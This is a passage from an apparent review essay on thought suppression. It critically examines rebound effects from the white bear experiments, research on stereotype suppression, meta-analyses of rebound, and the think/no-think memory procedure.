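Wegner and colleagues object that the other group's freedom was restricted too, since its members had to think of the bear for five minutes. If reactance were the explanation, these students should have been especially keen to avoid the bear when they were later told to suppress it. In the first experiment they were not, averaging 7.3 reports of the bear while suppressing, compared with 6.3 for the students who suppressed first.

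The second experiment supports reactance more than this argument implies. The expression-first group reported the bear 4.1 times while suppressing, against 9.2 for the ordinary suppressors. Reactance predicts this asymmetry, which is proportionally as large as the rebound. Wegner and colleagues say they don't know why it appeared. It might only mean that the expression-first students were tired of bears, and the time they spent talking about the bear shows no such difference. But the objection to reactance rests on one small experiment, and the second did not repeat its result.

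Reactance does not easily explain the Volkswagen result, because the students given that instruction were under the same prohibition as the ordinary suppressors. It also suggests that someone who decides for herself to suppress a thought should show little rebound, since she has nobody to rebel against. Negative cuing and ironic process theory both predict that she would still show it.

Jens Förster and Nira Liberman propose a different kind of motive in their motivational inference model. A student expects it to be easy not to think of a white bear, but the bear keeps coming to mind. She explains this by concluding that she must want to think about it. This inferred desire makes the bear come to mind more easily, and she acts on the desire when the experimenter lifts the restriction.

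On this model, the rebound depends on how people interpret their failures to suppress a thought. Slepian, Oikawa and Smyth (2014) explain in *Suppressing Thoughts of Evaluation* that people who expect suppression to be hard can blame intrusions on the difficulty of the task instead of inferring that they want the thought. So telling people beforehand that everybody finds suppression difficult should reduce the rebound. The negative cuing account doesn't predict this reduction, because the warning doesn't change the number of distractors. According to Niczyporuk, the model explains some findings that are hard to reconcile with ironic process theory.

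The 1987 results fit the model less well. Under the model, someone who keeps thinking of the bear while suppressing it has more evidence that she wants to think of it, so she should rebound more. Yet in the first experiment, how often students thought of the bear during suppression was almost unrelated to how often they thought of it afterwards, with a correlation of −0.10. (Wegner and colleagues used this result against an older theory, Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, in which people also infer their attitudes from their own behaviour.) With only 17 students in the group, though, the true correlation could easily have been 0.3 or more. The model also depends on how hard the students expected the task to be, which nobody recorded.

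The model also treats the rebound as the satisfaction of a desire, so the thought should lose its pull once the person has indulged it. The rising rate of bell rings after suppression seems to conflict with this prediction. However, five minutes may be too short for people to tire of thinking about white bears, and the rise was weaker in the second experiment.

### An instruction that names its target

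All of these explanations assume that suppression causes the thought to return. Michael Anderson's work on forgetting belongs to another tradition, in which an experimenter teaches people pairs of words, later shows them one word of a pair, and asks them to keep the other out of mind. The instruction never mentions that other word. According to Niczyporuk, Anderson and Huddleston argue that this is a crucial difference from the white bear task. A student told not to think of a white bear has to avoid the thought while remembering what to avoid, and these goals conflict.

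This resembles Wegner's monitor, because both require some trace of the unwanted thought to stay active. But the monitor runs during every deliberate attempt at suppression, including one that a person starts on her own. If Anderson and Huddleston are right, much of the difficulty comes from the wording of the task, and suppression should work better when nothing names the target.

Niczyporuk accepts that naming a thought activates it, but doesn't think this disqualifies the white bear task. People troubled by a thought in ordinary life usually know which thought it is, and participants in white bear studies generally think of the bear less while they are suppressing it. Naming also can't easily explain the rebound in the 1987 study, because the comparison group heard the bear named too. By the time they were asked to think of the bear, the suppressors had heard it named in two sets of instructions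 and the comparison group in one, but one extra mention seems a weak explanation for the suppressors thinking of it twice as often.

### Temporary accessibility or a changed disposition

The students presumably had no particular tendency to think about white bears before they arrived, so we can't use their results to judge whether an existing disposition persists through suppression. The results are evidence only about rebound, and even there, thinking of a bear more often for five minutes is not the same as becoming more disposed to think of bears, since a thought's accessibility can rise and fall within the hour.

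Leftover activation from the monitor would make the thought temporarily more accessible. So would naming the target, and any mention of a bear might have the same effect, even without suppression. Reactance involves a desire as well as accessibility, but the desire should last only as long as the person feels restricted. If a standing disposition is at work in reactance, it is the person's tendency to resist being told what to do, which she had before the experiment.

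Negative cuing is different because it involves learning. If the light switch now reminds a student of white bears, her disposition has changed, because she will think of them in a situation where she previously would not have. The change is probably minor, since Wegner and colleagues expect the associations to be weak, and most of them involve one room she may never enter again. But someone who suppresses a thought at home or at work would form the same associations in places she cannot avoid.

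The effects of motivational inference could be temporary or lasting. They would be temporary if the inferred desire disappeared once the person had satisfied it. But a man who keeps having a cruel thought, and concludes that he must enjoy it, may keep believing this about himself long after he has stopped suppressing the thought. The belief could then make the thought harder to dismiss each time it returned. Förster and Liberman's model doesn't require this further step, and the white bear experiments don't test it, because few people would be ashamed of liking bears.

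Temporary effects might also add up. Wegner and colleagues suggest that a person who is alarmed by a rebound may suppress the thought again, more urgently, and provoke another rebound, until a whim becomes an obsession. That would be a lasting change in disposition, and it could start from any of these mechanisms. An experiment with two five-minute periods can't show whether this happens. Wegner cites studies in which suppressed thoughts kept returning for days, which seems too long for activation left over from a single short task. But people who kept trying to suppress the thought during those days could have renewed its accessibility each time.

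## Experiments on suppressing stereotypes

Many adults are already disposed to use stereotypes, so psychologists can ask people to suppress one and test both whether an existing disposition survives suppression and whether it gets stronger.

### Essays, seats and reaction times

The skinhead study by Macrae and colleagues consisted of three experiments. In the first, British participants spent five minutes writing about a day in the life of a skinhead in a photograph, and some were told to avoid stereotypes. All of them then wrote about a second skinhead without that instruction. Raters found that participants who had been told to avoid stereotypes used the skinhead stereotype less than the control group in the first passage and more in the second.

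This result fits the definition of rebound, because the suppression had ended and the control group had also just written about a skinhead. The measure is also direct, since describing a skinhead in stereotypical terms manifests the disposition itself. But people choose what they write, and someone who has spent five minutes leaving out the fighting and the tattoos may just have more unused material for the second passage.

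In the second experiment, participants wrote one passage and then expected to meet the skinhead. He had supposedly stepped out of the room, leaving his belongings on a chair, and the experimenter asked the participants to sit and wait. Those who had suppressed the stereotype sat further from his belongings than the control group.

Unused material can't explain where someone sits, and people probably give the choice little thought. But people may keep their distance for reasons other than a stereotype. Goff, Steele and Davies (2008), in *The space between us*, found that White participants kept further away from Black conversation partners when they faced the threat of appearing racist. Neither explicit prejudice, which people report, nor implicit prejudice, which only indirect tests pick up, predicted that distance. An instruction to avoid stereotypes might make people similarly nervous,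 though presumably few would worry about seeming prejudiced against skinheads.

The third experiment measured how accessible the stereotype was. After writing their passages, participants saw strings of letters and decided whether each one was a word. The suppressors recognised words associated with skinheads faster than the control group did. Wyer, Sherman and Stroessner (2000), in *The Roles of Motivation and Ability in Controlling the Consequences of Stereotype Suppression*, point out that encountering a skinhead had already made the stereotype more accessible than no encounter, so suppression added to an existing effect.

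Reaction times are hard to fake, but they are weaker evidence about behaviour. A person who thinks the stereotype is nonsense might still recognise words related to it quickly after spending five minutes keeping them out of an essay. All three measurements came soon after the first passage, so none can show that suppression lastingly strengthened participants' disposition to stereotype.

Monteith and colleagues suspect that the essay task works differently from the white bear task. Someone avoiding thoughts of a white bear can think about anything else, whereas someone writing about a skinhead has to stay on the subject. The writer may deliberately call the stereotype to mind to check sentences against it, and so rehearse it. In a later study, prejudiced people who were told to avoid stereotypical thoughts while writing about a gay couple said afterwards that they had been very preoccupied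 with such thoughts, so they seem to have suppressed the stereotypes only in their writing.

Rehearsal could make a stereotype more accessible without the unconscious monitor that ironic process theory describes. However, the prejudiced people who received no instruction reported just as much preoccupation. If both groups spent the five minutes thinking about the stereotype, rehearsal alone doesn't explain why it would become more accessible for the suppressors. Perhaps checking a sentence against a stereotype strengthens the stereotype more than using it does, but nobody had tested that.

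### The same measures with another group

Kennedy (2009), in *Suppressing Stereotypes of the Poor*, used essays and seating distance to study a different stereotype, that of the poor Africans shown in charity advertisements. In her first experiment, with 29 participants, the suppressors' essays showed no sign of suppression, so the experiment provided little evidence about rebound. In the second, with 24, suppressors sat significantly closer than the control group to the seat of a supposed African student. In the third, with 35, suppressors approached poor Africans but kept away from wealthy ones.

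Kennedy expected the stereotype to be partly favourable, and she thinks people moved closer because the favourable part rebounded. She may be right, but if sitting closer and sitting further away can both count as rebound, almost any seating result would qualify. Her explanation needs separate evidence about which part of the stereotype became more accessible.

Her fourth experiment, with 70 participants, was meant to supply this evidence. Compared with the control group, suppressors tended to name the ink colour of words about poor Africans faster when the words were favourable and more slowly when they were unfavourable. Kennedy infers that suppression had brought the favourable traits to mind. But in the colour-naming experiments behind ironic process theory, slow responses were the sign that a word was accessible. By that standard, her result suggests that suppression had brought the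 unfavourable traits to mind.

Kennedy changed the group, so her findings don't contradict the 1994 result. But they make it harder to treat the distance between two chairs as a measure of how strongly someone is disposed to stereotype.

### Suppression that nobody asked for

Experiments in which people suppress a stereotype without being told to are a useful check, because no instruction mentions the stereotype. Monteith and colleagues describe one by Macrae, Bodenhausen and Milne, published in 1998, that varied how much people focused on themselves. Self-focus tends to remind people of their own standards, including any against stereotyping.

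Participants wrote about a male hairdresser, and those high in self-focus wrote less stereotypical passages than a control group whose self-focus was low throughout. The experimenters then reduced self-focus in some of the self-focused participants before everyone wrote about a second male hairdresser. The second passages by participants whose self-focus had been reduced were more stereotypical than their first, and more stereotypical than the second passages by the control group and by those who had remained self-focused.

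The last of these groups makes the experiment more informative than the skinhead study. Its members had already written one passage without using the stereotype and continued to avoid it, so the change in the others came from easing the suppression, not from time passing. This is what one would expect if self-focus had masked the disposition. The comparison with the control group adds the evidence of rebound. The researchers had to infer that self-focused people were suppressing the stereotype, because they directly observed only that the passages were less stereotypical.

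Wyer, Sherman and Stroessner produced a similar result in 1998 by reminding people of a social norm. Participants filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to African Americans. The researchers gave one group an instruction to suppress stereotypes, a second group only a hint that a student group concerned with racial equality was running the study, and a control group neither. Participants then read, in what they thought was a separate experiment, about a man called Donald, whose race the text did not mention and whose behaviour could seem aggressive. The first two groups both rated Donald as more aggressive than the control group did.

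Everyone had answered questions about African Americans, so the control group had them in mind too. The idea that rebounded was aggressiveness, which is part of the stereotype, and it then affected how participants saw a stranger. The experiment did not test whether participants would also have judged a Black man more harshly, and later work by the same researchers suggests that they might not have.

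### What suppressors remember

Avoiding a stereotype takes attention away from other things. Macrae, Bodenhausen and colleagues (1996), in *On resisting the temptation for simplification*, tested this by having people listen to a tape of a skinhead describing himself and, at the same time, respond as fast as they could to an unrelated signal. Slower responses meant that listening was taking up more of their attention.

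Monteith and colleagues report that the tape contained zero, one or five stereotypical statements. Listening was especially demanding only for people who were suppressing the stereotype and heard all five. These people also remembered relatively little of the neutral information, such as the speaker's age and address. Following the instruction to suppress took little effort when the tape contained no stereotypical statements.

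In a second experiment, the speaker was elderly. Every participant heard the same 12 stereotypical statements, including one about a weekly game of bingo, and 18 others. Seven days later, participants who had suppressed the stereotype recalled more of the stereotypical statements than the control group did, and fewer of the others.

Leftover activation probably wouldn't last a week, but it isn't needed to explain the result. The suppressors had paid attention to different parts of the tape while it was playing, and the difference persisted in their memories. The result also doesn't show that they had become more disposed to stereotype old people in general. They had formed a more stereotypical picture of one old person, although someone who repeatedly forms such pictures will collect a good deal of apparent evidence for the stereotype.

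### Sexist completions under time pressure

Wegner, Erber and Bowman studied what happens while people are still suppressing a stereotype. They asked people to complete sentences such as "Women who go out with a lot of men are...", which could end with a neutral word like "popular" or with an insult. They told half of the participants not to be sexist. Within each group, half had to answer at once and half had ten seconds.

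With ten seconds to answer, people instructed to suppress sexism made fewer sexist completions than people given no instruction, but under time pressure they made more. Wegner counted this among the ironic effects of mental control, but Monteith and colleagues deny that the result shows rebound. They argue that the hurried suppressors should be compared with people who had no instruction and plenty of time, and the suppressors made only about as many sexist completions as those people did. In their view, time pressure had simply stopped the suppression from working.

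Monteith and colleagues are right that this isn't rebound, if only because the suppression had never ended. Whether it is an immediate enhancement effect depends on the baseline. They compare the hurried suppressors with people who had neither the instruction nor the time pressure. But people who were equally hurried and had no instruction also made fewer sexist completions than the hurried suppressors, so among hurried people the instruction did increase sexist completions.

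Together, the two comparisons imply, oddly, that people given no instruction were less sexist when they had to answer at once than when they had time to think. The hurried baseline is the right one for measuring what an instruction does to people in a hurry. There is reason to prefer the unhurried baseline for testing whether suppression can push people beyond their ordinary level of sexism, and suppression did not raise sexism above that baseline.

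### People with little prejudice

Monteith, Spicer and Tooman doubted that everyone who suppresses a stereotype rebounds, so they recruited people who had scored either high or low on a questionnaire about prejudice against gay people. The participants wrote about a gay couple, with or without an instruction to avoid stereotypes. Then, in a supposedly separate study, they saw nine lists of ten words for six seconds each and wrote down as many as they could remember. Some of the words, such as "artistic" and "immoral", belonged to the stereotype.

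Prejudiced participants who had been told to suppress stereotypes remembered more of the stereotypical words than prejudiced participants who had written freely. They also remembered more of these words than the low-prejudice participants, for whom the instruction made no difference. All groups remembered the other words equally well, so the difference was not due to better memory overall.

Low-prejudice participants showed no rebound, but they wrote few stereotypical statements even without the instruction. Either they had little to suppress, or those in the control group were suppressing stereotypes anyway. In the second case, both groups could have rebounded equally, and comparing them would not have revealed it. To check for this, the experimenters had another group write about their last holiday. The low-prejudice participants remembered no more stereotypical words than the holiday writers,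 whether or not they had received the instruction, so a hidden rebound is unlikely.

The low-prejudice participants probably did have stereotypes to suppress, because a separate sample of low-prejudice people, writing under the instruction, said that stereotypes came to mind. The participants may have been better at dealing with them. Monteith and colleagues suggest that such people have had years of practice and have their own beliefs ready to replace the stereotype, much as the red Volkswagen replaced the white bear.

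Monteith and colleagues expect more trouble for people in between, who sincerely want to be unprejudiced but still react negatively when they see a picture of a Black person. Russell Fazio and colleagues identified such a group in 1995. For these people, stereotypes come to mind easily, and they often fail to live up to their standards. Failure may make them anxious, and anxiety uses up the attention that suppression requires, so one failure could lead to another. Monteith and colleagues still advise them to keep trying, on the grounds that they are still learning. That hope is reasonable, but the review cites no study that followed such people over time to see whether they improved.

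### Motive and spare attention

Monteith and colleagues think the choice of skinheads made rebound easier to find. People generally say that stereotyping skinheads is acceptable, so when the experimenter stopped asking participants to avoid it, they had no reason of their own to keep avoiding it. Most people do have such a reason when the group is a racial minority. Monteith and colleagues accept that suppression can make a stereotype more accessible, but deny that people will then use it.

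In another experiment by Monteith, Spicer and Tooman, people wrote passages about two gay couples, and the suppressors were told to avoid stereotypes only in the first. Even the prejudiced suppressors did not rebound in the second passage, which was slightly, but not significantly, less stereotypical than that of the prejudiced control group. Yet in the experiment with the lists, other prejudiced suppressors had remembered more stereotypical words. Together, the two experiments suggest that the stereotype had become more accessible but that participants kept it out of their writing, probably because the earlier instruction had reminded them how others might judge them.

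Wyer and colleagues tested the objection with racial stereotypes. In their first experiment, 124 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara wrote about an African American or Asian American man in a photograph, and half tried to avoid stereotypes. Then, in a different room with a different experimenter, they read a story about a man called Robert that contained equal amounts of material for the two stereotypes. Robert shoved his way onto a bus and got lost on the way to a museum, but he also discussed foreign affairs and let people push in front of him. The story either gave him the same race as the man in the photograph or didn't state his race.

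The second experiment had 162 participants, and Robert was always the same race as the first man. Half had to remember an eight-digit number while they read about him. The researchers excluded 17 people who forgot more than half of the digits. The table gives average ratings of how well Robert fitted the stereotype, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Robert | Suppressed the stereotype earlier | Did not suppress it | Difference |
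|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, race not stated | 5.17 | 4.65 | 0.52 |
| Experiment 1, same race | 5.07 | 4.99 | 0.08 |
| Experiment 2, same race, no number | 4.88 | 5.04 | −0.16 |
| Experiment 2, same race, eight-digit number | 5.40 | 4.73 | 0.67 |

Suppression made a significant difference when participants didn't know Robert's race, and when they knew it but had to remember a number. Wyer and colleagues conclude that people can avoid using a stereotype that suppression has made accessible if they have both a motive and enough spare attention.

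The evidence for the role of motive is weaker than the evidence for the role of attention. The first experiment would show that stating Robert's race matters only if its two differences, 0.52 and 0.08, differed significantly from each other. A gap that large would arise by chance more than one time in five, so it isn't enough that one difference was significant and the other was not. The corresponding test in the second experiment was barely significant, and part of that result comes from people who had not suppressed anything, whose ratings were lower when they had a number to remember. Neither experiment measured anyone's motives, and Wyer and colleagues rely instead on earlier research into what American students think about racial stereotyping.

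They also consider how the motive might work. If the suppressors had started suppressing again when they read that Robert was Black, their ratings should have fallen below the control group's, as the stereotypicality of their essays had. The two groups' ratings were about the same, so Wyer and colleagues think participants more likely based their impression on Robert's behaviour, which is called individuation. Because his behaviour was mixed, both groups would have formed a similar picture of him. Renewed suppression and raised accessibility could also have cancelled each other out within each person. Or perhaps only some of the suppressors started suppressing again. Wyer and colleagues argue against this last explanation because the suppressors' ratings should then have been more spread out than the control group's, and they were not.

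On any of these explanations, participants kept trying to avoid the stereotype after the experimenter's instruction ended. When people have their own reasons to keep it out of their judgements, the second passage or rating doesn't show how they would behave without any restraint. Having to remember the eight-digit number seems to have removed this remaining restraint. Wyer and colleagues point out that everyday distraction, tiredness and anxiety also reduce people's attention, so rebound may be more common outside the laboratory than in it.

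An unpublished study by Pressly and Devine comes close to testing the skinhead objection directly. They chose people who thought it wrong to stereotype African Americans but not skinheads. After suppressing the skinhead stereotype, these people rated a man more stereotypically if they knew he was a skinhead than if they knew nothing about his group. After suppressing the stereotype of African Americans, they rated a man less stereotypically if they knew he was Black. They even rated him less stereotypically than did people who had suppressed nothing and did not know his race.

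The contrast supports the view that people's standards determine whether they use an accessible stereotype. It is less clear whether the skinhead result was a rebound, because people would presumably rate a man as more like a skinhead after learning he was one, even if they had never suppressed anything.

Skinheads were probably an easy case, but the rebound effect also appeared with hairdressers. Racial stereotypes rebounded too when the person being judged had no stated race or when the judge was distracted. The objection applies to the open use of a stereotype against a group that people feel they ought to treat fairly.

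### Effects on the suppressor

Suppressing a stereotype can make it come to mind more easily, and it may then even affect how people see themselves. Wyer, Mazzoni and colleagues (2010), in *When Not Thinking Leads to Being and Doing*, asked 80 students to write about either inventors, stereotyped as creative, or mathematicians, stereotyped as logical. Half of the students tried to avoid the stereotype.

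The students then sorted words as fast as they could with two keys. Someone who associates herself with creativity should be quicker when words like "me" and words like "original" share a key. Students who had suppressed the inventor stereotype associated themselves with creativity more strongly than those who had described inventors freely. Suppressing the mathematician stereotype likewise led students to associate themselves more strongly with logic. But when the researchers asked students directly how creative and logical they were, suppression made no difference to their answers.

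A second experiment measured performance in 82 members of the public. People who had suppressed the inventor stereotype thought of more uses for objects such as a brick and a paper clip, and those who had suppressed the mathematician stereotype solved more logic problems. It would be surprising if avoiding any mention of logic for five minutes made people better at it, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

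If the results hold up, they suggest that rebound happens because suppressing a stereotype makes it easier to think of, which affects whatever people do next, rather than because it strengthens their urge to stereotype. The participants had no grudge against inventors, and nobody asked them to judge one. The comparison group had used the same stereotype openly for five minutes, so the extra effect came from suppressing it, not just from having it in mind.

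### Taking the other person's perspective

In *Perspective-taking*, Galinsky and Moskowitz (2000) looked for a way to avoid stereotypes without making them more accessible. They showed 37 students a photograph of an elderly man sitting near a newspaper stand and asked them to describe a day in his life. A third of the students tried to suppress stereotypes, a third imagined the day as if they were the man, and a third received no further instruction.

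After about 15 minutes of arithmetic, the students decided whether strings of letters were words. Five of the words belonged to the stereotype of elderly men (lonely, dependent, traditional, stubborn and forgetful), and five equally negative ones did not. The students then wrote about a second elderly man without special instructions. Raters scored the essays from 1 to 9.

| Measure | No instruction | Suppression | Perspective-taking |
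|---|---|---|---|
| First essay, how stereotypical | 6.8 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
| First essay, how favourable | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.8 |
| Time to recognise stereotypical words | 510 ms | 451 ms | 529 ms |
| Time to recognise other words | 515 ms | 523 ms | 516 ms |
| Second essay, how stereotypical | 6.1 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| Second essay, how favourable | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.8 |

Both strategies made the first essay less stereotypical, but only suppression left the stereotypical words quicker to recognise. This repeats the 1994 reaction-time result with a different group and a longer delay. Perspective-takers were 19 milliseconds slower than the students with no instruction, but that gap is small for groups of about a dozen. The experiment supports the claim that taking someone's perspective doesn't make the stereotype more accessible, but it doesn't show that the stereotype became weaker.

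The suppressors had just shown the most accessible stereotype of the three groups, but their second essays were clearly less stereotypical than those of the students given no instruction. This finding did not repeat the 1994 result. The suppressors seem to have kept suppressing after the instruction lapsed. From the essays alone, a rater would have judged them as free of the stereotype as the perspective-takers.

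For a third essay, the students saw a photograph of a young African American man. Hardly anyone wrote stereotypically about him, whatever their earlier instructions, and students said afterwards that they had taken care not to. Students in the control group said this too, so they were a poor baseline for this essay. The perspective-takers again wrote more favourably than the others, although nobody had asked them to take this man's perspective.

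Galinsky and Moskowitz argue that perspective-taking helps because a student who imagines being an old man has to think about herself, and then describes him partly in terms she would use for herself. In a second experiment, perspective-taking reduced stereotyping of the elderly and increased the overlap between students' descriptions of themselves and of old people. In a third, it reduced favouritism between arbitrarily created groups by making people think better of the other group. Perspective-taking may therefore work by giving people something to think about other than the stereotype, which is also how thinking about the Volkswagen is supposed to have helped.

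### Aiming to be fair

Ironic process theory also implies that people would do better to aim at a state of mind than to avoid one. Monteith and colleagues explain that when someone tries to think fairly, the monitor searches for any thought unrelated to fairness. Because this includes thoughts about the weather or dinner as well as stereotypes, the monitor should do less to make stereotypes in particular accessible. They cite a report by Peter Gollwitzer and Gordon Moskowitz that a firm intention to be fair and unbiased may prevent a stereotype from coming to mind.

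In 1996, Blair and Banaji flashed a word associated with one sex before a man's or woman's name. People normally identify a name's sex faster when the word matches it, as when "nurse" comes before "Jane". Some participants were told to expect the opposite pairing, a man's name after a stereotypically female word. When they had two seconds between word and name, they were faster with the pairing they expected. With only about a third of a second or less, too little time for deliberate effort, the usual advantage of the stereotypical pairing disappeared.

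This result differs from successful suppression. The stereotype had less influence at a stage where it had more in the skinhead study, so under these conditions people had less to mask. However, the effect lasted only as long as an artificial expectation in a laboratory task, and people who had held the stereotype all their lives presumably still held it afterward.

Holding egalitarian goals for a long time might have a more lasting effect by weakening the disposition to stereotype itself. Monteith and colleagues point to several studies in which negative stereotypes of African Americans came to mind automatically for some people much more than for others, and suggest that years of commitment and practice may explain the difference. But these studies compare different people at one time. Those with the weakest stereotypes may have worked to get rid of them, or they may have grown up with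 weaker ones and found it easy to be egalitarian. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to measure the same people before and after the years of practice.

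## How well the rebound effect holds up, and when suppression works

Most experiments on rebound tested a few dozen people, and their results often conflict. A meta-analysis combines such experiments by converting their results to a common scale and averaging them, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Wang and colleagues did this in 2020 for 31 studies of thought suppression published between 1987 and 2015.

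The effect sizes are given as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. A positive *d* means suppressors had more of the unwanted thought than the comparison group, or it was more accessible to them. The last column shows the average corrected for bias, as explained below.

| When researchers measured the thought | Results | Participants | Average *d* (95% confidence interval) | Corrected *d* |
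|---|---|---|---|---|
| During suppression, no cognitive load | 35 | 1,537 | −1.38 (−1.84 to −0.93) | −0.53 |
| During suppression, cognitive load | 7 | 355 | 0.34 (0.07 to 0.61) | 0.52 |
| After suppression | 41 | 1,636 | 0.19 (0.02 to 0.35) | −0.07 |

The rebound in the bottom row is small. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.19 puts the average suppressor above about 58% of the comparison group, where 50% would mean no difference. If the comparison group thought of a white bear 15 times on average, with a standard deviation of 8, the suppressors would think of it one or two more times on average. The confidence interval, the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well, barely excludes zero.

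The effects during suppression are larger. The average suppressor had less of the thought than about 92% of the comparison group when they had attention to spare, but more of it than about 63% when they were under mental load. Ironic process theory predicts this reversal, but the evidence under load comes from only seven results. Most of those studies used indirect measures such as reaction times, and the one study that relied on people's own reports found no reversal.

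Only three results, from 81 people, are available on rebound after suppression under load. The average effect was 0.08, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.90, so Wang and colleagues' prediction of a rebound in that case has barely been tested.

### A comparison group told to concentrate

Wang and colleagues included only studies whose comparison group tried to think of the target. They left out comparisons with people who thought freely, because ironic process theory concerns attempts at control that backfire, and those people weren't trying to control their thoughts. This is a reasonable way to test the theory, but it doesn't tell us whether suppressing a thought is worse than leaving it alone.

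The −1.38 is large partly because people think of a target, such as a bear, very often when they are trying to. Load also makes concentrating harder, so part of the 0.34 may come from the comparison group thinking of the target less. The suppressors may have thought of it no more than they would have without a task.

Suppression could cause a rebound even if its true average effect, compared with deliberate concentration, were zero, because both could leave people thinking of the target more than if they had done neither.

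The same criterion excludes almost all the stereotype experiments. In the skinhead study, for example, the control group wrote without special instructions instead of being told to concentrate on the stereotype. Wang and colleagues cite that study in their introduction but did not include it, and they could not obtain enough data from the unpublished experiment on sexist sentence completions. Only one of the studies they included, a 2007 paper by Galinsky and Moskowitz, mentions stereotypes in its title. Their average mostly covers other thoughts, such as white bears, worries and past relationships, so it neither confirms nor refutes that stereotypes rebound.

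### Small studies and missing results

A small study gives a noisy estimate, and it will usually reach statistical significance only if it happens to overestimate the effect. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will tend to exaggerate. Wang and colleagues looked for this by fitting a line to the results:

*d* = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × SE²

SE is a study's standard error, which shrinks as the study gets larger, so *b*₀ estimates the effect in a study of unlimited size. Suppose the average *d* is 0.50 in studies with a standard error of 0.4 and 0.14 in studies with a standard error of 0.2. If these invented points are plotted against SE², the line through them falls to 0.02 when the standard error is zero.

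With the real data, the corrected rebound was −0.07, not significantly different from zero. The correction also reduced the effect of suppression without load from −1.38 to −0.53, but it remained significant. The evidence that people can suppress a thought for a few minutes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the thought rebounds afterwards.

Wang and colleagues give reasons to doubt the correction. It assumes that every study estimates the same true effect, whereas their main analysis allowed the true effect to differ between studies. It is also less reliable when results vary as much as these do. And it infers bias from a pattern in published results, without confirming that anyone withheld other results. Small studies might find larger effects for another reason, such as closer supervision of participants.

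However, another of their results suggests that the larger studies found little rebound. When they averaged the 38 rebound results obtained without load, giving larger studies more weight, *d* was only 0.03, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10. This average also assumes a single true effect, but it doesn't depend on extrapolating a line.

Two earlier meta-analyses also found a rebound. Abramowitz, Tolin and Street (2001) found a small to moderate one, and its size depended on which thought people suppressed and how researchers measured the rebound. People with clinical diagnoses showed no larger a rebound than others, although few studies included them. Magee, Harden and Teachman (2012) found a small rebound. Wang and colleagues searched the reference lists of both papers and drew on some of the same experiments, so the three meta-analyses are not independent confirmations.

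In her 2025 review, Niczyporuk points out that the rebound was numerically reversed in 18% of the results in the 2001 meta-analysis and in 46% of those in Wang and colleagues' meta-analysis. If suppression made no difference, about half the results would be reversed by chance. She concludes that research has not convincingly demonstrated paradoxical effects of suppression.

The average rebound effect of 0.19 may hide real differences between situations. Wang and colleagues' estimate of how much the true effect varies implies a standard deviation of about 0.4 across studies. With that much variation, roughly a third of true effects would be below zero and a few would be large rebounds. Nobody can yet say reliably which situations produce which effects.

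More recent work on sounds is also hard to interpret, because the results are mixed and so many measures could count as a rebound. In *No sound is more distracting than the one you're trying not to hear*, Kolbeinsson, Asutay and colleagues (2022) asked people to shut out a background noise while memorising letters, and gave a control group no instruction about the noise. When the noise was neutral, suppressors later responded faster on two other tasks but did not rate the noise as louder. When it resembled tinnitus, they rated it as louder and made more errors while it played. Kolbeinsson and colleagues call this preliminary support for a rebound.

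### What the instructions left open

Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024), in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing*, object to the white bear instructions. Telling people to "try not to think" of something leaves open how to do it. One student might try to block out all thoughts, while another thinks of a pink elephant or daydreams about dinner. The experimenters also did not check whether students kept making an effort. They asked students to ring the bell "every time" the bear came to mind, which implied that it would.

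Because participants chose their own methods, it is hard to say which method causes a rebound, if any does, though the experiments are still relevant because people choose their own methods in ordinary life too. The implied expectation of failure might increase thoughts of the bear during suppression, but it is less clear why it would increase them afterwards. Under the motivational inference model, it should reduce these later thoughts.

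Mamat and colleagues also criticise the experiments on cognitive load. In the word association task, people had to suppress one word, listen to others and respond to them, so they kept switching between tasks. Switching may interrupt suppression before it has time to work, and resuming an interrupted task takes extra effort. Mamat and colleagues suggest that a load without switching might not harm suppression, but they cite no experiment that compares the two kinds of load.

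Interruption alone also doesn't explain why suppressors overtake people who are trying to concentrate, since load interrupts both groups. Switching tasks would also have to make the forbidden word more accessible, and Mamat and colleagues think it may. Even if they are right, the practical risk remains, because everyday distractions often involve switching tasks.

Niczyporuk points out that it is unclear whether a fleeting memory of the instruction counts as thinking about a white bear, so people may count their thoughts differently. Reaction times avoid this problem and usually show paradoxical effects, but they don't consistently correlate with how often people report the thought.

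### The think/no-think procedure

Research on memory suggests that suppression can keep working after people stop trying to suppress a thought. In the think/no-think procedure, which Anderson and Green introduced in 2001, people first learn pairs of words, such as "waffle" and "maple". They then see the first word of some pairs many times each. For some of these cues they have to recall the second word, and for others they have to keep it out of mind for a few seconds. The remaining pairs don't appear in this phase. Finally, people take an unexpected memory test on all the pairs.

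The pairs that didn't appear provide the baseline, because practice improves memory and comparing suppressed words with practised ones would show little. People recall fewer suppressed words than baseline words, even though the cues kept reminding them of the suppressed ones. Psychologists call this suppression-induced forgetting. It persists when experimenters pay for each correct answer, so people are probably not just withholding words they remember.

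Someone may fail to recall "maple" because "waffle" no longer leads her to it, or because "maple" itself has become harder to retrieve. Researchers distinguish these explanations with an independent-probe test, which uses a new cue, such as "tree" and the letter M. With this cue, people should recall "maple" less often than baseline words if suppression inhibited the memory itself, but just as often if it weakened only the link with "waffle".

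The wording of the instruction matters for the same reason. Some experimenters tell people to block the word without replacing it, while others have them think of something else, as the students did with the red Volkswagen. A substitute might compete with "maple" when people see "waffle" without making "maple" harder to recall from "tree". Wiechert, Loewy and colleagues (2023) therefore used the first instruction in *Suppression-induced forgetting* when they tried to replicate the effect on both tests.

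Niczyporuk reports that studies usually find forgetting on the independent-probe test, but less reliably than with the original cues. Wiechert and colleagues suggest that the independent-probe effect may be real but smaller, so studies designed to detect the larger effect often miss it. They add that journals may be less likely to publish studies that miss it. Until larger studies resolve this, there is better evidence that suppression weakens a link between two words than that it inhibits a memory itself.

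### Attempts to replicate the forgetting

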